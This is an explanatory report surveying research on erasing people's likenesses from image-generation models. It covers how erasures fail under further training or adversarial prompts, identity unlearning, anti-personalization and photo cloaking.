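The best celebrity results come mainly from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Newer models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 use a different kind of network that processes text and image together, so it may not be obvious where to apply a method designed for cross-attention layers. Li and colleagues checked 22 earlier methods and found that 19 had published tests or code for the first generation of Stable Diffusion, five for FLUX and one for Stable Diffusion 3.

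An erasure method that works on one model can be nearly useless on another. Li and colleagues adapted UCE to Stable Diffusion 3 and tried to erase six concepts, including nudity and Van Gogh's style, but none of them was a person. After the edit, the target concept was absent from 35.1% of pictures, barely more than the 31.4% without it. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, UCE had raised the figure from 14.2% to 68.7%. But UCE completely erased Einstein and Merkel from FLUX.1 dev, so its failure on Stable Diffusion 3 doesn't rule out success on other new models or with other kinds of concept.

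Li and colleagues' method, CeFlune, finds the parts of the network that respond to a concept and then retrains only those. Its success rate was 96.8% on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3. For celebrities, they show only example pictures and give no success rate.

TEA is easier to transfer because several models use the same text encoders. Farashah and colleagues retrained the encoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5 to erase nudity, then put two of them into FLUX.1 dev without further training. The share of hostile prompts that produced nudity fell from 66% to 25%. Some of the remaining cases were probably false alarms, since the nudity detector also flagged clothed people with bare shoulders. The researchers tested celebrities only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so TEA's results for people may not carry over to other models.

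None of these celebrity tests covers an editor that receives a reference image. Ge and colleagues found that in FLUX.2, faces mostly pass from the photo to the new picture without going through the text. Changing only what a name means to the model would probably not stop a user who uploads a photo of the erased person.

### Is the person gone, or only harder to reach?

A model that no longer draws Hathaway when given her name may have lost the ability to draw her, or only the link between her name and her face. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, call the first case removal and the second avoidance. They tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten objects and three art styles, so their results apply to people only by analogy.

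With ordinary prompts, the erased concept appeared in less than 5% of pictures for every method. An automated search for other inputs brought it back in 71% of pictures with UCE, 66% with ESD-x and 32% with ESD-u. The concept returned in 0.6% of pictures with gradient ascent, which trains the model in reverse to make the concept less likely, and in 6% with STEREO, which repeatedly searches for such inputs and erases what it finds.

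The more thorough methods also did more damage to the models' ability to draw unrelated things. Models edited with gradient ascent drew these correctly in about 52% of pictures and those edited with STEREO in 53%, compared with 70–75% for UCE and both versions of ESD. Lu and colleagues conclude that ESD and UCE mostly make a model avoid a concept, while gradient ascent comes closer to removing it. They add that the division isn't absolute. In one case, models that had resisted the search for inputs produced a church again after the researchers changed how the picture was generated.

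Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a concept corresponds to a whole region of possible inputs and its name is only one point in that region, so other inputs can still produce the concept after the name is erased. They found several distinct inputs that each produced the same concept, then erased them together. A further search still recovered the concept 85% of the time after they erased two inputs, but only 3% of the time after they erased three, presumably because three were enough to span most of the region.

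TEA shows that a model can strongly resist hostile prompts without losing what it learned about a person. Its image network is identical to the original, including whatever it learned about Hathaway's face. It withstands searches for prompts that would produce the face because the retrained encoder rarely passes on anything that would make the network generate it.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *VISUALERASE* that a test of erasure should bypass text altogether. They tried this on models from which earlier methods had erased Van Gogh's style. When the style had been erased with STEREO, one of those methods, six text-based attacks each recovered it in at most 4% of pictures, but a text-free attack recovered it in 46%. On the unedited model, the text-free attack succeeded 76% of the time.

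Their own method trains on pairs of pictures. To erase Taylor Swift from Stable Diffusion 1.4, they took 50 pictures of her and replaced the face in each with an invented one, keeping the pose, clothes and scene. Training adds noise to the original picture, z, to give αz + σε, where ε is the noise and α and σ set the proportions. Normally, the correct answer is ε. VisualErase instead trains the model to give the answer that would lead to the edited picture, z′:

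ε + (α/σ)(z − z′)

The extra term is the difference between Swift's face and the invented one, scaled to the noise level. The model is trained to produce this output both with the prompt and with an empty one, so the edit doesn't depend on her name. A separate training goal keeps its predictions for the edited pictures close to those of the original model. The most successful of seven attacks recovered Swift 8% of the time. For Van Gogh's style, none of the seven succeeded, and general picture quality stayed close to the original.

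Recovery tests can't fully settle whether a model still contains information about an erased concept. Lu and colleagues searched for erased concepts using several tools, including textual inversion, which was originally developed to get models to draw new subjects from example pictures. When it brings back an erased concept, some of the information may come from the examples rather than the model. Tests that give the model part of a picture have the same problem. A low recovery rate is also ambiguous, since a badly damaged model may fail to draw a church because it draws many things badly.

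The most convincing evidence of removal would show that the erased subject can rarely be recovered and that pictures of everything else are undamaged. VisualErase comes close to showing this for one painter's style. Its evidence for people is limited to one singer on a 2022 model, and up to 8% of attempts to recover her still succeeded.

Blocking the usual path to a concept, without removing the concept itself, may be enough on a hosted service, where users can't alter the model and the provider can limit what they send to it. The difference matters more if users have the model's files, because further training can bring an erased concept back. Farashah and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

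## Does erasure last, and can it cover people the model never learned?

Companies often keep training an image model after they release it, perhaps to improve how it draws hands or to add a style, and users of open-weight models do the same. This training can change the weights that an earlier erasure edited. If it brings the erased person back, a good test result from the day of the erasure is weak evidence about the model people use a month later.

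### Training on other people can bring someone back

In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues used seven methods to erase 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then trained the edited models on 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities. Before and after this training, they prompted them with the erased names and used the GIPHY detector to count how often the named celebrity's face appeared.

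| Method | Recognised after erasure | Recognised after further training |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% |
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% |

SDD and SalUn had not erased the celebrities well even before the extra training. EraseDiff is more worrying because its erasure looked perfect until then. In a test with ten celebrities erased by MACE, just 20 training steps brought some of them back.

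Training on pictures of Kate Upton can help a model draw Andrew Garfield after he has been erased, because learning her face may partly undo the erasure of his. Each training step changes many weights at once, so it can be pictured as an arrow. If the arrow for learning new faces is at 80 degrees to the one that would restore an erased face, 17% of its length (the cosine of 80 degrees) still points toward restoring it. Over a thousand steps, that can add up. Suriyakumar and colleagues derive a minimum size for this effect in a simplified, linear model. The minimum depends on the smallest overlap between the new training directions and the forgotten ones, so it drops to zero if even one training direction has no overlap. The argument makes the results plausible, but it can't be used to predict how much of a person's likeness will return in a real model.

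UCE held up far better than the rest. The researchers suspect this is because it redirects the name straight to a broader concept, such as "a person".

In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) found that erased concepts came back even after training on general or unrelated prompts. They tested up to seven erasure methods on each of ten concepts, including a golf ball, Van Gogh's style, nudity and three celebrities (Brad Pitt, Angelina Jolie and Lionel Messi). After each erasure, they trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ten other subjects in turn, using 50 pictures of each. They made these pictures with a different model and removed any that contained the erased concept.

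*The Illusion of Unlearning* counted a concept as revived only if a classifier found it in at least 30% of pictures and the CLIP score came within 0.02 of the original model's. The classifier found the three celebrities in 3–8% of pictures after ESD and in 52–55% after all ten subjects. The rule can miss a partial return. After MACE, detections of Pitt rose from 4% to 33%, but this didn't count as a revival because the CLIP score stayed too low. UCE also looks less durable here than in the test with 100 celebrities, since detections of Pitt rose from 4% to 24%.

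### A defence tested on a painter and a golf ball

Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, add a short hardening stage after erasure. They choose reference concepts that resemble the erased one, run prompts for them through the model and record the signals entering each layer. From these, they compute the main directions the layer uses for the reference concepts. The model then trains for 100 more steps, and the software removes the part of each update that lies along those directions:

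g′ = g − gP

Here g is the proposed change to a layer's weights, and P is the matrix that picks out the part of g to remove. The researchers reason that the erased concept shares these directions with its lookalikes, so blocking them should prevent the concept from returning by the easiest routes.

The software filters updates only during the 100 hardening steps. Whoever trains the model later uses ordinary, unfiltered updates, so their claim of a guarantee against revival is too strong.

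Hardening had mixed results when Aladawi and colleagues trained models further after erasure. Without it, Van Gogh's style, erased with ESD-u, returned at checkpoint 6, and the classifier detected it in up to 71.4% of pictures. With hardening, the peak was 28.6%, just below the 30% that counts as a revival. For a golf ball erased with ESD-u, hardening delayed the return from checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 4 and cut the peak from 75% to 40%. It didn't delay the golf ball's return when they used ESD-x.

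Meta-Unlearning, an older defence that simulates later training while it erases, had the opposite result. It kept the golf ball from returning, but Van Gogh's style returned at checkpoint 7. It also took about two hours and over 40 GB of graphics memory, compared with six minutes and 12 GB for the new method.

Neither comparison included a person, and it is unclear whether a face would behave more like a painting style or a golf ball. Reference concepts that look like golf balls, such as pearls and eggs, protected better than tennis balls and other sports equipment. If the same holds for faces, the provider would need to find lookalikes for each erased person.

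Erasure can still be useful on a hosted service, where the provider controls all further training. The provider can test every erased name after each update and repeat the erasures that failed, though this ongoing work grows with the list of names.

### Removing a face instead of a name

Suppose Anna Schmidt, a school secretary, asks a provider to remove her from an image model that never linked her name to her face. Erasing her name would only change which stranger appears when someone types it. It would not stop a former partner from uploading her photo to generate images of her.

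To protect her, the provider would have to change how the model responds to her face. Researchers call this identity unlearning, and two 2026 studies tried it on different kinds of generator.

Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026), in *PIU*, worked with Arc2Face, a model that receives a face embedding of 512 numbers instead of a written description and generates portraits of that person. Their method retrains about 4% of the weights so that the removed person's embedding produces someone else's face. They call this other person the anchor. The training target resembles the one in ESD, with the anchor in place of the empty prompt:

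target = ε\*(anchor) − η[ε\*(person) − ε\*(anchor)]

The frozen original model makes the predictions for both the person and the anchor. With η = 1, the target overshoots the anchor's prediction by the difference between the two. A second training goal, with ten times the weight, keeps the predictions for other faces unchanged.

An anchor face too similar to the removed person's leaves them recognisable, while a very different one lowers picture quality. The researchers chose anchors with a cosine similarity of about 0.2 to the person.

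They tested 50 people with an average of 15 photos each, using about two-thirds of the photos for training. These are the average similarity scores between the generated faces and the real people:

| Model | Person to be removed | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Arc2Face, unedited | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| UCE, adapted to faces | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| WID, an earlier identity method | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| PIU | 0.31 | 0.72 |

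In the same photo collection, scores above 0.6 almost always meant the same person, and the closest match between different people was typically about 0.25. PIU's 0.31 is therefore near the level of a lookalike. A drop in similarity does not by itself show that a person has been removed. The adapted UCE's score fell to 0.59, but software that matched each picture to the nearest known person still picked the removed person about as often as it correctly identified the others. WID removed people almost as well as PIU but badly damaged everyone else's likeness.

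Cancino Estrada and colleagues started from a fresh copy of Arc2Face for each of the 50 people, so no model had more than one person removed. They left repeated removals to future work. These people were in Arc2Face's training data. The method needs only photos, so in principle it should work for someone the model has never seen, but the study didn't test this.

#### Changing how the model reads a photo

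In *IREU*, Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied generators that take a photo and a text prompt, which is closer to what a hosted editor does. In their main test model, FastComposer, an image encoder turns the photo into a list of numbers, and the rest of the model uses those numbers to draw the person. IREU retrains only the encoder and needs one photo of each person to be removed.

The method begins by putting another face on the photo while keeping the rest of the scene. Comparing the encoder's numbers for the two versions shows which ones respond to identity, and IREU selects the 40% that change most. It then computes a new target for the original photo:

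z̃ = z + α(M ⊙ Δz)

Here z is the encoder's original list, Δz is the difference between the two versions, and M sets the other 60% of the differences to zero. The multiplier α = 100 pushes the selected numbers far from their original values. The encoder learns to output z̃ for this person and leave its output for other people unchanged.

After the researchers removed one person, the model's pictures of that person had a similarity of 0.01 to the photo used for training and 0.15 to other photos of them. The second figure matters more, because an abuser may well have a photo the provider never received. For people who weren't removed, pictures made after the change had a similarity of 0.85 to those made before it.

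With five people removed, the score for unseen photos stayed at 0.15, but the score for pictures of everyone else fell to 0.78. In the same test, a simpler version that altered all the encoder's parameters produced pictures of other people with a similarity of only 0.01 to their own photos, so the model had practically lost the ability to depict anyone.

Shi and colleagues also asked 54 people whether pairs of pictures, generated before and after erasure, showed the same person. They said yes 7% of the time when one person had been erased and 12.5% when five had. Because participants only compared generated pictures, the test doesn't measure how often a sister would recognise someone from their hair and build.

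The altered encoder also worked in another generator, PhotoMaker, without further training. A provider whose products share an encoder could make one change for all of them. But neither study tested an editor such as FLUX.1 Kontext, which handles reference images differently, so it is unclear whether identity unlearning would work on the tools that now make it easy to create a likeness from a single photo.

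Both methods effectively store a face register in a model's weights, so they have the same problems as a register with identity checks, twins and people who want to edit their own portraits. The provider wouldn't need to compare every upload with a database, but it would have to keep Anna's photos, or ask for them again, to remove her from its next model.

### Can someone work out who asked to be removed?

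A provider that promises to keep removal requests confidential might still reveal them by publishing the edited model. In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) built a program called TRACER that compares an edited model with its original and identifies the erased concepts from a list of candidate words. It runs in seconds and doesn't require the number of erased concepts or the erasure method as input.

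The researchers counted a success only if TRACER recovered the exact set of erased concepts. In every test on erased objects, it did so for at least 94% of models, and usually for all of them. The tests covered twelve erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a few on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. Comparing pictures made before and after erasure was much less effective, finding between 16% and 52% of the concepts when five were erased.

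Deng and colleagues say such a program could expose, for example, people removed from a model for privacy, but they tested only objects and art styles. Whether private individuals are also at risk depends on what the attacker has.

TRACER needs the weights of both the original and the edited model, so users of a hosted service, who have neither, can't run it. The risk arises when a company publishes an edited version of a model whose original is already public. Anyone who can compare the two has the original, in which nobody has been erased, so the removal doesn't stop them. The edited version may only give them a list of people who wanted protection.

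The program also needs a list of candidate names, so it can't produce the name of someone the attacker has never heard of. But a stalker who wants to know whether a particular woman asked to be removed could add her name to the list. The program might struggle to distinguish one Anna Schmidt from other Annas and Schmidts, and no one has published a test of this. If it can, erasing the name of someone the model never learned would do more harm than good, because the edit could reveal her request without stopping anyone from using her photo.

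Identity unlearning can expose people without putting their names into the model. If someone gives the model a photo of Anna and keeps getting another woman's face, while photos of other people work normally, they can guess that Anna asked to be removed. They could do this on a hosted service too.

A company could make the comparison harder by never releasing the unedited weights. It could also erase decoy names along with the real ones, but each decoy would use some of the model's limited capacity for erasure.

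### One request per person, on every model

No published test comes close to the number of requests a popular service might receive. In *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the longest series of removals covered here, deleting up to 300 training photos of faces from one model, one after another. They removed single photos, which is easier than removing a person from every possible picture.

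Later deletions undid earlier ones, even though the model never saw the deleted photos again. A photo counted as forgotten if its copy-detection score stayed below 0.7. After 300 deletion requests, between 8% and 54% of the photos that had passed this test failed it, depending on which of five existing methods was used. The researchers' own method, LASTING, reduced this to 3%. It searches for slightly altered versions of each photo that the model still handles well, and trains against those.

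LASTING took 960 seconds per photo on a single high-end graphics processor. At that speed, one model could handle 90 requests a day, and a million would take about 30 years. Processing requests in batches might be much faster, but Kim and colleagues tested them in sequence. IREU's training time grew faster than the number of people on its list, from 1,000 steps for one person to 12,000 for five.

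There may also be a limit to how much can be erased from a model. Deng and colleagues found that beyond a certain number of objects, methods either erased poorly or damaged the model. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, they could reliably erase five objects with ESD, ten with MACE and 20 with UCE, the most they tried. Celebrity names may be easier to erase, since UCE handled 100 in a test by Suriyakumar and colleagues. Erasing a million faces would be a different problem, because almost every user would resemble someone on the list.

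The work also multiplies with the number of models. A company with four image models would have to process Anna's request four times, unless the models shared a suitable encoder. It would also have to test each model again after every update, and start over with the whole list when it trained a new model from scratch. A face recognition gate handles the same request by storing one more embedding, which every model on the service can use at once. If Anna changes her mind, the provider can delete the embedding.

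## Can a model be kept from learning a new face?

Erasing Anna from an image model wouldn't stop someone from teaching it her face afterwards. Personalization can do this with a few photos from her social media profile, even if the model's original training data didn't include her. A company that trains models for its customers can check the photos first, but a developer that releases a model's files has to make later training on Anna's face fail, which is much harder.

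### What changes when a model learns a face

The lightest method, textual inversion, adds a new word to the model's vocabulary. The software runs the usual noise-prediction training on photos of Anna, with the new word in the prompt, but adjusts only the list of numbers that represents the word. Because the model's weights stay fixed, the word can only steer the model toward a face it can already draw. *Latent Diffusion Unlearning* (Devulapally, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method needs three to five photos.

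DreamBooth retrains the model itself, again with a new word that stands for the person. *Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics* (2026) also gives three to five as the number of photos. Training on so few pictures can have a side effect that Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Perturb a Model, Not an Image*, call language drift, in which the model starts drawing Anna even when the prompt doesn't contain her word. To prevent this, DreamBooth trains on pictures of other people at the same time:

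loss = ‖ε − ε̂(x, c)‖² + λ‖ε′ − ε̂(x′, c′)‖²

The first term teaches the model Anna's face. In it, x is a noisy photo of Anna, c is a text containing the new word, ε is the added noise, and ε̂ is the model's prediction of that noise. The second term preserves what the model has already learned about people in general, using a noisy picture of somebody else, x′, and a text that mentions a person without the new word, c′. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

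LoRA makes this kind of retraining much cheaper. As Zheng and Yeh (2023) explain in *IMMA*, it leaves a weight matrix W as it is and learns a separate change, which it builds from two thin matrices:

new weights = W + AB

A 3,072 by 3,072 matrix has 9,437,184 numbers. At rank 16, A is 3,072 by 16 and B is 16 by 3,072, so they have 98,304 numbers in total, about 1% as many. The low rank restricts the change to combinations of 16 patterns, but adding one face to a model that can already draw people is a small change.

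At two bytes per number, the full matrix takes up 19 MB and the add-on 0.2 MB. In a model with 200 such matrices, the matrices would take up 3.8 GB, while a LoRA covering all of them would take up only 39 MB. Anyone who already has the base model can add Anna by downloading that one small file. Training also takes less memory because the software tracks updates for only 1% as many numbers, although it still runs the full model at every step.

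*IDDM* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 868,000 LoRAs trained in a single month on RunPod, a company that rents out graphics processors. The count isn't limited to LoRAs of people, so it shows how cheap the technique has become but doesn't measure how many private individuals it affects.

### Adapters that only need to see the face

A developer trains an identity adapter once, and it can then process a photo of anyone without further training. According to *DLADiff* (2025), these tools commonly use face recognition software such as ArcFace to turn the photo into a face embedding. The adapter converts the embedding into signals that steer the image model. Other portrait generators, including the two in which Shi and colleagues tested their removal method, use a general image encoder instead.

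A model can therefore draw Anna from the same numbers that a face recognition gate uses to identify her. Someone who stole a register of embeddings might be able to generate portraits of the people in it without any photos, using an adapter built on the same recognition software. This is another reason for providers to be careful about building such registers.

Researchers measure likeness differently, so it is hard to compare how close each method gets. Lee and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DreamBooth on four photos per person, and the resulting images scored 0.70 for similarity to the real photos. But they used DINO, a general vision model, so the score can also reflect pose, clothing and lighting. It can't be compared with face similarity scores, such as the 0.64 that GPT-Image-2 achieved from one photo, or the 0.55 that Shi and colleagues report for the one-photo generator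 FastComposer with people they had not removed.

### Checks at a training service

A company that trains models for customers is in a better position to ask for consent than one that edits single pictures. For example, Dai and colleagues describe how users of the avatar app Lensa uploaded a few selfies and received a set of generated portraits. An avatar service receives several photos of the same person and knows that the customer wants a model of that person's face, so it doesn't have to guess whether a face in the background matters.

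A training service could require a live capture of the person and compare it with every training photo, as ByteDance's consent check does for reference images. This would add little inconvenience per picture, because one check would cover a model that might produce thousands. But live checks can be fooled. Reality Defender got past Sora's with a deepfake, and a successful attack on a training service would yield a reusable model of the victim instead of one picture.

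A woman who consents to training a model for a set of business portraits has not consented to everything the model can draw. A service that keeps the model on its own computers can check each request and delete the model when she asks, but it can do neither once the customer has downloaded a LoRA.

A service can also inspect the finished model by generating a few dozen test pictures. If the faces all score as the same person, the model has probably learned a particular face. A content filter can check whether the model tends to produce nudity. The test can't distinguish a real woman from an invented character who looks the same in every picture, or show whether a real woman agreed. The tester also needs to know which word brings up the face. A company that trained the model knows it, but one that receives a finished LoRA from a user may not.

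These checks work only if the company handles the photos or the finished model. A customer who rents a processor and runs their own training software can bypass any check designed for an avatar service.

Dai and colleagues propose a different measure for services whose customers have consented. Their method, IDDM, changes the training so that the generated portraits still look good but are harder for face recognition software to link to the customer. It alternates between short rounds of personalization and small alterations to the training photos, and a setting controls how much likeness the portraits lose. This could help someone who posts an avatar under a pseudonym.

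Protection that only stops software from recognising a face would do little for the victim of a fake, because her friends may still recognise her. It could even make matters worse, because she would have more trouble finding copies of the picture with a face search.

### Rehearsing the attack

A developer that releases a model's files can't check what users do with them. Lee and colleagues therefore try to change the model in advance so that it fails to learn a chosen person. They call the result an anti-personalized diffusion model (APDM).

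The obvious approach would be to train the model to be as bad as possible at predicting noise in Anna's photos while staying good at other pictures. Lee and colleagues argue that these goals conflict. Their proof establishes little, because once training on any combined goal has settled, no further step improves both parts. Their experiment is more convincing, because the model's pictures kept getting worse as training went on, whatever balance they chose between the two goals.

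APDM instead pairs each photo of the protected person with a generated picture of an ordinary person, and compares the new model with the original on both. Let a be the increase in prediction error on Anna's photo and g the increase on the ordinary picture. Training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β(a − g)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

At the start, the two models are identical, so a and g are both zero and the loss is 0.69. With β = 1, if the error on Anna's photo rises by 2 and the other error doesn't change, the loss falls to 0.13. Any further increase would reduce the loss only slightly, so training does little to make the model even worse at Anna's photos. A second term, also used in DreamBooth, helps preserve the general idea of a person.

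The protection also has to survive later training, so APDM simulates that training. In each of 800 rounds, the software copies the model and trains the copy on Anna's photos for 20 steps, as an abuser would. After every step, it works out which change to the copy's weights would best restore the protection. It adds up the 20 changes and applies the sum to the model it is protecting. The process took about nine hours on one graphics processor.

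Lee and colleagues then tried to teach the protected model the person's face. These are the DINO similarity scores between the resulting pictures and the real photos, where lower means better protection:

| Later training | Unprotected model | APDM |
|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| The same, with 4 to 12 photos not used for protection | 0.69 | 0.16–0.20 |
| Custom Diffusion, a related method | 0.53 | 0.22 |
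| DreamBooth, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| DreamBooth, differing in one detail from the rehearsal | 0.68 | 0.40 |

The protection barely weakened on new photos of the person. This result matters most for a private individual, because an abuser will usually have pictures that the developer never received. Methods that alter the photos instead of the model did much worse in the same study, particularly when the abuser also had unaltered photos. The rehearsal also made a large difference, since APDM reduced the score only to 0.45 without it.

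The last row of the table is less encouraging. A small change from the rehearsed training restored much of the similarity, although the score stayed well below the unprotected model's.

A person may still be recognisable in pictures with a low DINO score. The protected model's pictures were also much poorer in quality, so part of the drop in score may come from damage to the whole picture. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) points out that a degraded picture still exposes its subject if she remains recognisable.

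Lee and colleagues also asked 25 people which of four pictures was hardest to recognise as the person in the reference photos. Participants chose the APDM picture 86% of the time, but the other three came from weaker defences. This comparison ranks the methods but doesn't measure how many viewers would still have recognised the person.

After protecting a person or a dog, the researchers checked that the model could still learn new subjects, and it learned a cat, a sneaker and a pair of glasses. A more serious gap is that they didn't report teaching the protected model another person's face. A model that could no longer learn any face would have passed the same test. That might be welcome for preventing abuse, but it would also stop people from making portraits of themselves.

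### Immunization and its blind spot

Research on model immunization, which began earlier, has the same aim but usually concerns art styles and objects. In IMMA, Zheng and Yeh state the problem as a contest between two sets of numbers:

choose θ to maximise L(θ, φ\*), where φ\* is the φ that minimises L(θ, φ)

Here θ stands for the weights the developer releases, φ for the numbers a user later trains, and L for the prediction error on the unwanted subject. In the inner problem, the user trains φ to make L as small as possible. In the outer problem, the developer looks for a starting θ that leaves L large even after the user's best effort. Solving the inner problem fully in every round would take too long, so IMMA simulates a single training step and starts the next round from the result.

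In one test, Zheng and Yeh applied IMMA to models from which ESD had erased one of ten objects. A classifier found the erased object in 1.3% of pictures. After a short LoRA training on that object, the figure rose to 45.5% without IMMA but only 2.2% with it. However, IMMA also reduced the share of correct pictures of the other nine objects from 70.6% to 49.3%. *GIFT* (2025), a later method, is designed to limit such damage by alternating between training on harmless subjects and training against the harmful one.

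IMMA did less well at stopping a model from learning something new. Zheng and Yeh tested it on ten objects, including a particular car and a particular purse, but no faces. On average, IMMA reduced the DINO similarity by 37% for textual inversion, 28% for DreamBooth with LoRA and 12% for ordinary DreamBooth. With ordinary DreamBooth, the immunized model learned two of the objects, a chair and a lighthouse, better than the original model did.

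*Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the user trains the model differently from the way the developer simulated. It covers IMMA and three newer methods, MIMA, CLAMP and CondNum, and changes one aspect of the later training at a time. The table gives the average reduction in similarity to the artists' styles for the three methods tested on image generators. A reduction of 20% means the immunized model's pictures were 20% less similar to the style than those of an untreated model after the same training.

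| Method | Training as simulated | After the most damaging single change |
|---|---|---|
| IMMA | 20% | 3% |
| CLAMP | 30% | 9% |
| MIMA | 21% | −5% |

The negative figure means the immunized model learned the styles better than the untreated one. MIMA immunizes a model against several concepts at once, here two or three artists, so it is the closest of the three to what a service with many protected people would need.

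Even using different pictures of the same style weakened the protection. Developers can't avoid this problem because they can't know which photos of Anna someone will use. When Li and colleagues had IMMA and CLAMP simulate a particular change in advance, less than half the original protection still remained in nine out of ten cases.

The starting values in the table are also modest. A 20% reduction, if applied to face similarity, would lower a score of 0.64 to 0.51, still about twice the score of a typical lookalike. This comparison is rough because the researchers averaged three general measures of image similarity, none designed for faces.

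Li and colleagues didn't test APDM, and its results for people are much stronger than IMMA's for objects. But like IMMA, APDM relies on a rehearsal, and its weakest result came when the training differed from that rehearsal. Until someone tests it as thoroughly, its score of 0.14 is best read as its performance against an abuser who behaves as expected.

### Anna has to ask before the release

Both APDM and IMMA need pictures of what they are meant to block. A developer could therefore protect Anna only if she had sent in photos before the model was released, perhaps years before anyone thought of misusing her pictures. Someone who asks a week after the release can at best be protected in the next version.

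Protecting each person also takes nine hours on one graphics processor, so protecting 1,000 people would take just over a year. More processors would shorten the wait, but Lee and colleagues protected only one subject per model. They left protecting several people, or adding a new person to a protected model, for future work. Models can regain the ability to depict erased people after training on other faces, so protecting a second person could plausibly weaken the protection of the first.

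The developer also can't recall models it has already released. Anyone who kept the files of Stable Diffusion 1.4 or FLUX.1 dev can still train that model on Anna's photos. A protected successor would help her only if abusers preferred it to the older versions, for instance because its pictures were much better. Even then, they could turn to another company's model.

Lee and colleagues present APDM partly as a way for service providers to meet their duties under European data protection law. But a provider that runs the training itself can screen uploaded photos with face recognition, which takes a moment instead of nine hours. Changing the weights makes most sense for downloadable models, because the developer can't control how people train them.

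### When one photo is enough

All these defences assume that an abuser has to train the model. Editors that work from a reference image and identity adapters need no training on the person, so a protection that makes training fail has no effect on them unless it also disrupts how the model handles the photo. The tests of APDM and IMMA didn't check for such disruption.

Shi and colleagues say APDM can't be applied to the mainstream methods for generating portraits, which work from an input photo without retraining the model. *No Way To Steal My Face* (2026) found that defences that alter photos to disrupt training are also ineffective against methods that don't train. Shi and colleagues instead retrain the encoder that processes the photo, which addresses these methods more directly, but they have only shown this for up to five people.

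Training a model is now mostly unnecessary for someone who wants one humiliating picture of a colleague. Training is still useful for making hundreds of pictures of the same woman with a face that stays consistent from every angle. It also makes abuse easier to pass on. Each person who uses an image editor needs a photo of the victim, but a LoRA, a small add-on file trained on her face, lets people make pictures of her without one, even if they have never seen her or her profile.

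## Can people protect their own photos before posting them?

Anna could use image cloaking herself, whereas every safeguard so far depends on a company or a developer. Before posting a photo, she runs it through software that makes small changes to the pixels, chosen to keep image models from using the photo properly. The photo should still look the same to her friends.

### How a cloak works

A digital photo stores each pixel as three colour values between 0 and 255. A cloak adds a small number, δ, to each value x, and a limit called the budget, ε, caps the size of every change:

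x′ = x + δ, where −ε ≤ δ ≤ ε

With a budget of 4, a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 116 to 124. The software feeds the photo to an image model and works out whether raising or lowering each value would mislead the model more. It nudges each value in that direction, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats these steps, often a hundred times or more.

Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A photo of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values. Suppose raising or lowering any one value by one level shifts some number inside the model by 0.00001. If the software moves every value by four levels, each in the direction that disrupts the model more, the shifts add up to about 31. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the number by only about 0.04. Real models aren't this simple, but the example shows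 why a cloak can disrupt a model far more than ordinary graininess does.

### Cloaks against training

Some cloaks are meant to stop people from training a model on someone's photos. Training lowers the model's prediction error on the photos, so these cloaks are designed to keep that error high. Anti-DreamBooth, from 2023, alternates between training a stand-in model on the person's photos and altering the photos to raise that model's error.

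Devulapally and colleagues published a different approach in October 2025. Their software converts the photo into the compressed form that an image model uses and then into noise. A small network shifts that noise slightly, and the model turns it back into a picture in four steps. Many steps would smooth the shift away, but after four, enough of it remains to disrupt later training while the picture stays close to the original. Once the network has been trained, protecting a photo takes less than 0.2 seconds.

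They compared this trajectory-shift method with older cloaks by training Stable Diffusion on the cloaked photos, after first running software designed to strip cloaks out. These are the results for one set of celebrity portraits:

| Cloak | Similarity to the real face | Pictures with no detectable face |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.82 | 48% |
| MetaCloak | 0.78 | 56% |
| Trajectory shift | 0.58 | 82% |

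The new method also changed the photos less, with an average squared change per pixel about a ninth of Anti-DreamBooth's. But a similarity of 0.58 is high for a supposedly protected face, and it presumably covers only the pictures in which the software found a face. The comparison also used textual inversion, whereas Anti-DreamBooth was designed to resist DreamBooth. All the tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, which are now old.

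As *NullEdit* (2026) points out, these cloaks don't directly constrain an editor that uses a photo without training on it.

### Cloaks against editing

PhotoGuard, also from 2023, was an early cloak against direct editing. One version changes the photo until the editor's encoder compresses it into a form resembling that of a plain grey image, which leaves the editor with little of the original to work from.

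VETO, the method that Grebe and colleagues introduced in 2026, interferes at a later stage. While an editor such as FLUX.2 draws a new picture, each region of that picture gives a weight to every region of the source photo and takes in more information from the regions with higher weights. A region where an eye is forming would normally give most weight to the eye in the photo. VETO spreads these weights out by maximising their entropy:

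H = −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ

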